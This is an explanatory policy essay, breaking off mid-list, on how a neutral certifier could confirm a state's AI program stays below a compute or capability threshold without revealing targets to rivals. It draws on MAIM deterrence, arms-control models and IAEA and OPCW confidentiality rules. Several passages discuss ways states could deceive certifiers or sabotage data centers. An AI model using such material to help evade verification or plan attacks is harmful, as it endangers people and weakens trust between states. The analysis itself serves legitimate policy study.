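# Third-party certification of how far a national AI program is from a dangerous threshold, without exposing it to attack

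## Why would a state want its distance from an AI threshold certified by someone else?

Third-party certification of AI progress applies an idea from arms control to advanced AI. Two rival states agree on a threshold, a level of computing power or AI capability that either would consider dangerous to cross. A neutral body or a tamper-resistant technical system then examines one state's AI program and issues a certificate, a signed statement that confirms one agreed claim about the program and discloses nothing else. The claim is deliberately coarse, either a yes or no or one of a few wide bands. For example, it might be "no training run above this size", with size measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The other state learns the answer without learning where the data centers are or how to attack them.

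The public record up to 21 November 2026 contains no certificate of this kind between any two states. There are only proposals, and a fear that makes them worth considering.

### The threat of sabotage

Suppose a government believes that its rival is months away from an AI system that would let it dominate everyone else. Waiting could be fatal if the belief is right, but striking would start a needless conflict if it is wrong. A rival that really is years away would want its adversary to know this, but it can only show this by disclosing something about its program.

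In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a theory of deterrence on this predicament. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they argue that any major power would act to stop a rival from acquiring it alone. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, echoing mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state disables the threatening project before it succeeds. Its options escalate from spying and covert tampering to open cyberattacks and then missile strikes on data centers.

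To make the standoff more stable, the same paper proposes that states make the escalation ladder clear to one another, keep large data centers away from cities, and accept more transparency and inspection so that nobody attacks a facility that only runs consumer chatbots. It also suggests that AI systems could carry out the inspection and report only whether a site complies, which would be close to a coarse certificate.

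MAIM depends on rivals being able to see how close each other's programs are to superintelligence, and Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that they may not be able to. Chips, computing power and data centers are the easiest things to watch, but they are poor guides to progress because better algorithms can substitute for hardware. His example is DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model released in January 2025 that surprised senior American officials. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to catch, and the work may be spread over many laboratories and sites. The spying that MAIM requires is also provocative, since an agent sent to measure a rival's progress can just as well steal the rival's work.

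Arnold then asks what mistakes would follow. American analysts might see China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it is racing to build superintelligence, when the chips were meant for a national cloud service. Or they might miss a new model architecture. Because a state could lose everything by making the second mistake, each side feels pressure to act on thin evidence and knows that the other does too.

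In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that this is a complaint about superintelligence races in general and that MAIM did not create the problem. They may well be right about that. But they also grant that poor visibility plausibly pushes states toward early or miscalculated escalation, and this is the only part of the dispute on which the case for certification depends. Both sides of the argument think better information would make a mistaken strike less likely. (A certificate about computing power would do little for Arnold's worry about algorithms.)

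Certification is in tension with MAIM in one respect. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to stay both visible and vulnerable, while a certificate that withholds useful targeting information provides only visibility. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. That worry seems overstated for certificates, since they leave a rival with the same means of sabotage it had before.

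### Why a state's own word does not settle it

Other states can learn almost nothing from a state's own announcement of how far along it is, because a state has the same reason to say it is nowhere near a breakthrough whether or not it is close to one. Arnold expects governments to go further and run disinformation campaigns that understate their progress, which he regards as rational for anyone who wants to avoid sabotage.

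Promises about intentions are no more reassuring. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that superintelligence would serve only peaceful purposes. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, written by independent scientists, makes a similar point about regulation, that reporting by developers themselves does not remove the need for outside verification.

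The suspicion between Washington and Beijing extends to proposals for limits. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

### Why the rival's inspectors are no better

If a rival can't trust a state's word, it could send inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that states rarely allow this because the access needed to show compliance also reveals their weaknesses. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons also learns things that would help in attacking it.

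They put the point in a model with two states, one that might arm and one that monitors. Let τ be the probability that the monitor catches secret arming in a given period. The arming state will keep its word only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret effort succeeds, k is the cost of that effort, and δ is the weight a state puts on the next period. G is how much better off a cheating state is once armed than once punished, and S is the benefit of the deal, which the state loses if its cheating is discovered. The bracket on the left is the chance of discovery, either because the effort succeeds and everyone notices or because it fails and the monitor catches it. So τ has a minimum, which rises as cheating becomes faster or more rewarding. A decisive AI capability looks close to the worst case for both speed and reward.

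The level of inspection, τ, also has a maximum. As τ rises, the monitor learns more that would help it in a fight, and past some point it would gain more from using that knowledge than from keeping the deal. If the maximum is below the minimum, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides, and they will keep arming.

If the monitor can learn about compliance without improving its prospects in a war, Coe and Vaynman show that a deal always exists, however strong the temptation to cheat, and that monitoring need not be perfect. This result is the theoretical case for a certificate, which is meant to raise τ without giving the rival anything it can use in a war. The support it offers is limited, because the model assumes both states know exactly how much a given inspection would reveal, and no two governments would agree on that figure for a data center.

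Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. It still had a great deal to hide about Saddam Hussein's security. The office charged with concealing the weapons programs also guarded him, and he lived in the presidential palaces, which were plausible hiding places. The United States was meanwhile helping people who wanted to overthrow him. Washington took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and that mistake contributed to the 2003 war.

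Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its forces because inspectors would have found how little it had, and France might then have stopped relying on British protection. A state that lags badly in AI could want secrecy for the same reason, which is an argument for certifying only that its distance from the threshold falls within a wide band, rather than certifying a measured distance.

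The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is the encouraging case. Talks stalled in the early 1980s over an American demand for inspections anytime and anywhere, terms that American officials eventually realized they could not accept themselves. The later proposal limited intrusive inspection to one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing details of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had also come to think that inspection would embarrass their military more than endanger it.

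Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their study account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. We can't infer from that figure, or from three hand-picked settings, how many agreements the trade-off prevented. But the settings do establish that governments worried about the trade-off in their private documents and turned down deals because of it.

### Three parties

In their conclusion, Coe and Vaynman suggest solving this problem by giving the access to a third party that reveals only whether the state complies. The arrangement has three roles.

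The inspected state runs the AI program and opens it to examination. The certifier examines the evidence and issues the certificate. The relying state receives the certificate and decides whether to believe it. Technical papers usually call the inspected state the "Prover" and use "Verifier" loosely for either the certifier or the relying state. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), for instance, the Verifier may be a government body or a third party. The distinction between certifier and relying state matters here because the purpose of third-party certification is to have someone other than the worried state examine the evidence.

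Under a limit on the size of training runs, for example, the inspected state first declares its data centers and chips. The certifier checks the declaration against records of chip use and power consumption, and perhaps by visiting. It may see nearly everything a saboteur would want, but it passes on only the agreed answer, with a date and a signature. An article in War on the Rocks sketches a similar go-between for the United States and China, a jointly governed secretariat that would receive narrowly specified records and request further access when something looked wrong.

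Coe and Vaynman name two fears that limit the scheme. The state relying on the certification may suspect that the certifier is biased and would withhold evidence of cheating. The inspected state may suspect that its rival has agents inside the certifier. The second fear has a precedent, since the CIA reportedly penetrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says one attraction of building the checks into hardware is that a third party everyone trusts is hard to find.

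Certification does not make a state want restraint if it doesn't already. A state below the threshold gains from certification if it fears sabotage more than it values surprising its rivals. A state about to pull decisively ahead would have little reason to take part, as the War on the Rocks article concedes.

### What the certificate must leave out

Targetable detail is any information that would help a saboteur, but a certifier has a legitimate use for almost all of it. The pairings below follow from the sabotage ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* and the War on the Rocks account of what monitors of AI computing would learn.

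| Detail | Why a certifier would want it | What a saboteur could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Site locations | To compare declared sites with satellite images | Aim missiles or place agents nearby |
| Power and cooling | To test whether energy use fits the declared work | Disable a substation or a cooling plant |
| Chip stocks and network layout | To work out the largest possible training run | Find the bottleneck or the part with no spare |
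| Workload and outage records | To add up the computing behind each run | Pick the moment when an attack costs most |
| Software and firmware | To check that the measuring tools are honest | Look for flaws to exploit |
| Guards, access rules and staff | To judge whether anyone could falsify the records | Plan a break-in or recruit an insider |

A state can hide these details, but it has to declare the whole program, because a certificate covering all its training runs would be false if an undeclared site held a larger one. A big program is also hard to conceal. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centers are so large and give off so much heat that a state cannot easily put them underground. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s relied on similar visibility to limit battleships without inspections, since spies and newspapers could see a battleship being built.

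The inspected state admits that it has an AI program but keeps what happens inside it secret. The program's location is partly secret, since a rival may already have photographs of every large site and still not know which one is running the model it fears.

Three technical terms come up constantly in proposals for doing this.

- A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a record now without revealing it. If the state later changes the record, the fingerprint no longer matches.
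- An attestation is a message signed by hardware that states which software it is running and in what configuration. Someone far away can check the signature, though the check is only as good as the hardware behind it.
- A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Two parties can agree on a program, run it there on data that each keeps private, and learn only the result.

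However, the UN Scientific Advisory Board judges that this sort of confidentiality is unlikely to hold against a state using all its capabilities.

### Where diplomacy stands

The closest thing in actual diplomacy is a planned hotline for AI incidents, which Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to carry notifications, such as word that an autonomous agent had broken into the other country's systems. On 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Exchanging testing methods would still not let anyone certify the results.

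When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Trump said on the same trip that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of the technology. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought even the modest September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

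## What could a certificate say about distance from a threshold?

A government that fears a rival's AI program wants to know how many months remain before the rival acquires a decisive capability. No certifier can vouch for such a forecast, because a certifier can examine only what a state has already built and done. The certificate therefore has to cover something measurable that roughly correlates with the danger. There are five main candidates.

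| Claim | What it measures | Evidence the certifier needs | How it can be true yet misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run below X FLOP | Computing spent on the biggest single model | Chip inventory, activity logs, energy records, reruns of sampled work | Better algorithms get more out of the same computing, and a larger run may start next week |
| Total chips held | The ceiling on future runs | Counts at each site, factory output, customs records | The state rents chips abroad, or uses chips outside the agreed definition |
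| Share of compute used for training | Current priorities | A label for every large workload | The share falls while the total rises |
| No model above capability level L | What existing models can do | Tests of every model, including unreleased ones | The tests are weak, or a model sits just under the line |
| Share of AI research led by AI | How far research is automated | Sampled staff tasks and a rating for each | AI can speed up research a great deal without leading it |

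### Computing power

Most proposals start with a limit on the size of the largest training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024) use this limit as a main example in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* because the size of a pre-training run is sometimes a proxy for risk. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. They would prefer that states approve a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is safe, but they think the science is too immature.

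In one method, each data center keeps a register of what its chips did, and the certifier checks part of it by rerunning some of the work. The certifier then adds up the unexplained chip-hours. If there are too few for a forbidden run, the claim stands.

To rule out a forbidden training run, a certifier needs a nearly complete record of how a state's chips were used. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, or 3.6 × 10^18 an hour. A run of 10^27 FLOP then takes about 280 million chip-hours. A state with a million such chips has 8.8 billion chip-hours a year, so the certifier must account for roughly 97 percent of them to rule out a single run. Electricity records offer a cruder check, because total energy use can be converted into an approximate number of operations. But Wasil, Reed and colleagues warn in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that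 such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. A gap of 3 percent would probably be smaller than the measurement error.

A worse problem is how quickly a state could cross the threshold. By the same figures, a million chips working together could finish the forbidden run in 12 days, or in under seven weeks at a quarter of that efficiency. Nuclear specialists use "breakout time" for the period a state would need to make enough material for a bomb once it decided to. A state with a huge stock of chips and a modest record of training has a short breakout time, so a certificate about its largest past run would be true but almost worthless as a warning.

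So a claim about past runs needs a claim about chips beside it. Inspectors can count chips on site, and customs records or factory output give them something to compare the count with. Wasil and colleagues list older chips and domestic manufacture as ways around customs checks. The agreed definition of an AI chip matters too. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 digest of Scher and Thiergart's paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states will eventually have to revise that definition as algorithms improve. And small sites count, because Scher and Thiergart expect distributed training to let clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. (Sites that a state never declares are a separate difficulty.)

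The share of compute used for training is the least useful of the five, though it seems less sensitive to disclose because it doesn't reveal totals. A state that cuts training from 40 to 20 percent of its compute while its chip stock grows fourfold has doubled the compute it uses for training.

Anthropic, the American company behind Claude, has published a figure of this type. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6 percent of the company's computing for AI research went to safety work in one sample week of July 2026. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12 percent. Both numbers can be right, and a government would announce the one that suited it. The company also had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. An accountant would classify their computing as inference (running an existing model) rather than training, although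 their job is to help build the next model.

### How quickly a compute band ages

A worked example shows what a relying state could get from a band. It is illustrative, and no government has proposed these numbers. The threshold is a training run of 10^27 FLOP and the certificate reads "10 to 50 percent", so the state's largest run so far lies between 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run grows by a factor of g each year and has reached a fraction s of the threshold, the time left in months is

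12 × ln(1/s) / ln(g)

With compute growing fivefold a year, a state at the top of the band is about 5 months from the threshold, and a state at the bottom is about 17 months from it.

Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for whatever capability made 10^27 operations alarming, so a program can reach that capability sooner even if it reaches 10^27 operations no sooner. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model to put many different tests on one scale of ability, then uses that scale to estimate how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. The resulting estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, is about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Multiplying the central estimate by the growth in compute gives combined growth of thirtyfold a year.

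| Yearly growth | Months left at 50 percent | Months left at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Compute 5x, algorithms unchanged | 5.2 | 17.2 |
| Compute 5x, algorithms 6x | 2.4 | 8.1 |
| Compute 5x, algorithms 50x | 1.5 | 5.0 |

A range of 1 to 50 is very wide, and more data may not narrow it much, because the estimate depends on the level of performance chosen as the target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) re-examined an earlier finding that the compute needed to match a landmark 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68 percent a year. Choosing an easier or harder target could change that pace about tenfold. With hard targets, algorithms explained almost all of the gain, since older methods might never have reached them with any amount of compute. A threshold for dangerous AI is a hard target by design, so I lean toward the faster half of Epoch's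 range, though that is a guess.

Progress also appears to have sped up since Epoch made its estimate. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that scores for the company's models had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so a certifier who tracked only compute would have seen no speed-up.

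A prudent relying state would assume the top of the band, where the central case leaves about ten and a half weeks. METR needed eleven weeks to assess one company that had invited it in. Counting FLOP is easier than what METR assessed, and a standing inspectorate would work faster than assessors on a first visit. Still, a certificate that took eleven weeks to prepare could be out of date on the day it was signed.

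Negotiators could lower the limit over time as algorithms improve. A limit of 10^27 that fell sixfold a year would be 1.7 × 10^26 after one year and 10^25 after about two and a half years. Wasil and colleagues give 10^25 as the approximate size of the most powerful systems' training runs in 2024. By then far more data centers could break the limit, and the certifier would have to watch them all. Negotiators could instead keep the limit fixed and have every certificate expire after a few weeks. That seems easier to agree on, but it would require almost continuous monitoring.

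### Capability levels

A capability claim is closer to what the relying state fears, and it doesn't become outdated just because someone finds a more efficient way to train. Companies already publish such claims. Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological risk. CB-1 covers capabilities relevant to making known weapons, and CB-2 covers those relevant to making novel ones. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. A certificate would take a very similar form, since this claim places the model in one of three bands without revealing how or where Anthropic built it.

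The month before, Anthropic had placed its Mythos 5 model in the same band, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and warned that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A certificate that gave only the level would omit these caveats, so a state relying on it could not tell a clear pass from a doubtful one.

The evidence behind a level can also be thin. By February 2026 Anthropic's models had outgrown most of its tests of autonomous research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that its best model could not easily replace junior researchers. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size of the sample and the way the survey framed its questions.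 None of this shows that the conclusion was false. But a certifier who signed "below level L" on that basis would have been certifying the opinions of 16 people with an interest in the result. (Even good tests can miss abilities, especially if a state wants them to.)

Defining L as a score on a single test would not help for long, since most tests stop distinguishing between models within months or years. A combined scale like the one Ho and colleagues built would last longer, but L would be harder to explain because ministers would not know what a model with a score of 170 can do.

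The claim must also cover every model the state has, including those it has never released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's assessment covered three unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished between July and October. In July, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for AI dramatically accelerating research. In November, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that from her reading the company appeared to have crossed that threshold already, in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Both statements can be right, because the first is about a single released model in July and the second is about everything inside the company by the autumn. A certificate would have to specify both the date and the set of models, or a state could satisfy it by testing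 an old model.

### AI's share of AI research

If AI systems start doing most of the work of building better AI systems, every estimate in the table of months could shrink at once. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that any deliberate slowing of AI should begin by specifying how much automated research is likely to pose severe risks. They also list verification between distrustful parties among the technologies worth speeding up now. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests can't show how much AI is accelerating AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. To certify a claim about this acceleration, a certifier would therefore need to see how the inspected state's researchers spend their time.

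Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, is the most developed attempt at such a number. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research tasks from staff records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of work and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model graded the results on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop).

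At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading" the work. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that 26 percent of the company's AI research had reached that level by August, up from less than 1 percent in February. At AL3, AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. More than 90 percent of the research was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

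A certificate could state any of these figures. A rival would be reassured to read that "no AI research is fully autonomous" and alarmed to read that "AI collaborates on or leads nine-tenths of AI research", though both describe the same company in the same month. The ratings also came from Anthropic's own model, and a rival would be unlikely to accept a certificate based on the inspected state's AI rating its own contribution. However, Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor its key metrics.

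Even a perfect measurement of the share of work led by AI would not show how fast research is moving. People at Anthropic told METR that AI was accelerating their research mainly by assisting them, and much less by contributing autonomously. A program could therefore be certified as having a low share of AI-led work even if its research had doubled in pace.

It may be better to certify the speed-up itself. Anthropic tried something like this in its August risk report, stating publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in a confidential version and conceded that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two, though it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied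 a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A coarser certificate would not solve this problem. METR's interval for the rise in scores, 1.5 to 2.8, includes 2, so an honest certifier could not answer yes or no if asked whether progress had doubled. The answer "too close to tell" would be more truthful, but a frightened rival would read it as yes. Negotiators would do better to set the certified threshold well below the level they fear, so that doubtful cases arise while there is still time to investigate.

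METR's November assessment is probably the closest thing so far to a real certificate. METR, an outsider, saw Anthropic's secret data and published a broad conclusion, but Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and METR said that the public had to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal. Anthropic invited the examination and was not trying to deceive a hostile power, so the case shows that the format works between parties who broadly cooperate, but two rival states would demand much more of it.

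### What the relying state should then believe

How much should a certificate change a suspicious government's mind? Suppose it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival has secretly crossed the threshold. The certifier always clears an honest state but misses 30 percent of violators, clearing them by mistake. Out of 100 such situations, 80 rivals are honest and all get a certificate. Of the 20 violators, 6 get one too. The chance that a certified rival has crossed is

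6 / (80 + 6) ≈ 7 percent

If the certifier misses 70 percent of violators, 14 of them get through and the figure is 14 / 94, or about 15 percent, not much below the original 20. For the figure to fall to 1 percent, the certifier could miss only about 4 percent of violators.

Whether lowering the estimated chance of a violation from 20 to 7 percent prevents an attack depends on how much worse the government thinks being dominated would be than a needless war. In a crude model where a strike always works, the government attacks if the chance of a violation times the harm of being dominated exceeds the chance of innocence times the harm of a needless war. At 20 percent, it attacks if it thinks domination is more than 4 times as bad as a needless war. At 7 percent, that ratio has to exceed about 13. The better certificate therefore prevents attacks by governments whose ratio is between 4 and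 about 13, while the weaker one does so only for ratios between 4 and about 6. A government that regards a rival's superintelligence as the end of its existence may have a ratio in the hundreds, and neither certificate would prevent it from attacking.

A refusal is more dangerous than a weak pass. It would prove guilt only if the certifier cleared every honest state, and real inspectors lose records and misread instruments. If they wrongly refused a certificate to 10 percent of honest states, 14 violators and 8 honest states in every 100 states would go without one. A government that treated refusal as grounds for a strike would then be attacking an innocent rival more than a third of the time. The agreement would need to require a second round of inspection before a refusal had any consequences.

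Repeating the certification lowers suspicion much only if the errors are independent. Two certificates with independent errors would cut the 7 percent to about 2. But if the certifier missed a violator because it didn't know about the site of the forbidden run, it would miss the violator again next month for the same reason, and the suspicion should stay near 7 percent however many certificates arrive. Adding different kinds of evidence therefore helps more than collecting the same kind more often. Wasil and colleagues likewise argue for combining imperfect methods whose weaknesses do not overlap.

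The 30 and 70 percent figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team tries to cheat a verification system and another tries to catch it. Both governments could join these exercises on dummy data centers before either had to open a real one.

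## How have nuclear and chemical inspectors kept what they learn confidential?

Inspectors already visit sensitive nuclear and chemical plants and report on them to governments that distrust the owners. Confidentiality usually depends on rules about what inspectors may pass on. Such rules are not enough for nuclear warheads, because an inspector who saw inside one would already have learned too much. Weapons laboratories have therefore built equipment that keeps the secret details of a warhead from the inspector too.

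### Confidential reporting at the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its system, known as safeguards, is the closest existing match for a third party inspecting one state's AI program and certifying the result to another state. A state declares its nuclear material, the agency checks the declaration, and other governments receive a conclusion.

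Each state keeps accounts for "material balance areas", zones where the operator measures everything that enters or leaves. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains that a facility must list the type, quantity, form and exact location of all its material. Inspectors take their own measurements and work out

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

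The difference between recorded and measured material is rarely zero, because no instrument is perfect. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent. The uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times what the agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb. So the agency also uses seals and cameras, and it compares the accounts with open sources and information from other states. According to Krawec, it draws a conclusion on each country about once a year.

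The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model agreement for states that have renounced nuclear weapons, sets the secrecy rules for nuclear inspections. Paragraph 5 requires the agency to take every precaution to protect industrial secrets and other confidential information. The agency must not publish what it learns through safeguards or pass it on to any government, body or individual, with two exceptions. It may publish summaries if the states concerned agree, and it may give specific information to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it.

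The International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors consists of 35 governments, so a rival with a seat on it may receive more than the inspectors' conclusion. An AI certifier that copied the clause allowing this could legally share details useful for attacking a program with the state that relies on its findings.

Other provisions limit what the IAEA learns. It can require only the information it needs. If a state considers a design document especially sensitive, inspectors read it on the state's premises and leave it there. The state can also reject individual inspectors, although repeated refusals go to the IAEA's Board of Governors. These provisions could apply to data centers with little change.

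The model agreement is less helpful on military work. A state may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a permitted military use, such as fuel for submarine reactors. The agency learns the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material, but it has no right to classified information about its use. Governments would probably want the same exemption for military computing. If they got it, no certifier could honestly sign a claim about all of a state's training runs.

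IAEA confidentiality protects designs and trade secrets, but the names and sites of most declared nuclear plants are public. It wasn't designed to stop a rival from finding targets to attack.

### The chemical inspectors' rules

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, has much more detailed rules. Its inspectors enter commercial chemical plants as well as military sites. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, a state can designate anything it hands over as confidential. The state gets 30 days' notice before an employee gains access to confidential information about activities on its territory. Staff sign secrecy agreements that run for five years after they leave, and inspectors may not record anything they happen to see that is unrelated to compliance.

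Photographs and plans needed only for inspecting one facility can stay locked up there. Staff must also store information in a form that does not directly identify the facility it came from, as far as verification allows. This is probably the most useful rule in the Annex for a state worried about sabotage. When grading sensitivity, the OPCW (2008) considers the damage a disclosure could do and the advantage it could give to a particular person or state.

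The confidentiality rules are stronger than the remedies for breaking them. The director-general can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution, but the organization is not liable for breaches by its employees. A special commission handles disputes between the organization and a member. None of these remedies would help a state if a saboteur had already used leaked information to cut off its data center's power supply.

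The OPCW routinely gives member governments one another's declarations, rather than a certificate with little detail. Governments must protect the declarations at the agreed level of confidentiality, but a state that feared its rival would still consider this far too much disclosure.

During a visit, the host can also limit what inspectors see, a practice called managed access. The convention's rules for "challenge" inspections, which one member can demand of another at short notice, let the host cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers. Inspectors can pick buildings at random if they cannot visit them all. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the best evidence on managed access to secret sites comes from exercises.

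*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes an exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010. The British hosts played Torland, a nuclear-armed country, and the Norwegian inspectors played Luvania, a nuclear-free one. The hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how they made their weapon containers, so the inspectors could not identify routes for smuggling material out or judge whether seals on the containers would work. The inspectors also wondered whether the hosts could fool the radiation detector, and left unsure how the building fitted into the process of dismantling warheads.

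Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that both sides should agree on exact procedures long before a visit, because a host that improvises will restrict too much. They also suggested that states might exchange some classified details, such as how they guard a site, if the host could change its security afterward. A data center operator could change its guard schedules and access codes after sharing them, but it could not easily move a substation.

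### Breaches, attempted and alleged

Confidentiality rules protect a state only if the inspectors obey them and nobody else can reach the files. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched Iraq for banned weapons from 1991 to 1998, borrowed many of its inspectors and much of its equipment from governments. In January 1999, American officials told the New York Times that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. In March, the Washington Post, citing government employees and documents, reported that US intelligence had eavesdropped on the Iraqi military for three years, using UNSCOM as cover without its knowledge.

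The claim that the United States used UNSCOM's inspections for its own intelligence is well supported, though the public evidence is press reporting rather than a full official account. Critics also alleged that this intelligence was used to help choose targets for the American and British bombing of December 1998, which is plausible but much less certain. UNSCOM's successor addressed divided loyalties by hiring its inspectors as UN employees instead of borrowing them from governments. An AI certifier would also have to worry about who supplies its equipment.

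The OPCW case involved outsiders. On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence stopped four Russian officers who had parked a rental car beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. The trunk contained equipment for intercepting Wi-Fi traffic and login details. The Dutch government expelled the men, and in October it published photographs of the equipment. The US Justice Department charged them the same day. Russia denied they were spying. The published evidence of an attempted intrusion is strong, but it does not show that the officers obtained any inspection data.

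Iran's accusations against the IAEA are much harder to assess. On 12 June 2025, the agency's Board found Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attack on 22 June. Iran accused the agency of passing information to Israel, including the identities of nuclear scientists whom Israel killed. It also said the agency's reporting had prepared the way for the attack. Rafael Grossi, the director general, dismissed the idea that an agency report could have caused the war.

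Iran's public case relies largely on documents that it says its agents took from Israel. Those documents don't establish that the agency leaked information, and Israel has many other ways to find Iranian scientists. The timing of the attack doesn't settle the question either, because the Board's finding was a public political act, not a breach of confidence. A few days earlier, Grossi had accused Iran of obtaining confidential documents belonging to the agency.

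The IAEA owed Iran the usual duty of confidentiality under Article 5 of their agreement, but a state has no way to check whether the agency has kept such a duty. In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, partly over an alleged but unproven leak. Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed enrichment sites that November, when the agency's Board again demanded an account of Iran's enriched uranium.

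### Measuring a secret and showing only a light

An information barrier is equipment that measures something secret and displays only an agreed answer, so secrecy does not depend on the inspector's discretion. The best-documented design came from the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002, in which the United States, Russia and the IAEA looked for a way to verify plutonium from dismantled weapons.

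The parties first had to decide how much to prove. Shea recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that they considered verifying warheads and identifying their model. They settled for accepting plutonium in secret forms without establishing that it had come from a warhead. They also searched for an instrument that could not pick up classified information, but found none. The remaining option was to put an intrusive instrument behind a barrier.

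Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe how the barrier works.

1. The host puts a closed container into a shielded chamber, which blocks stray electronic signals.
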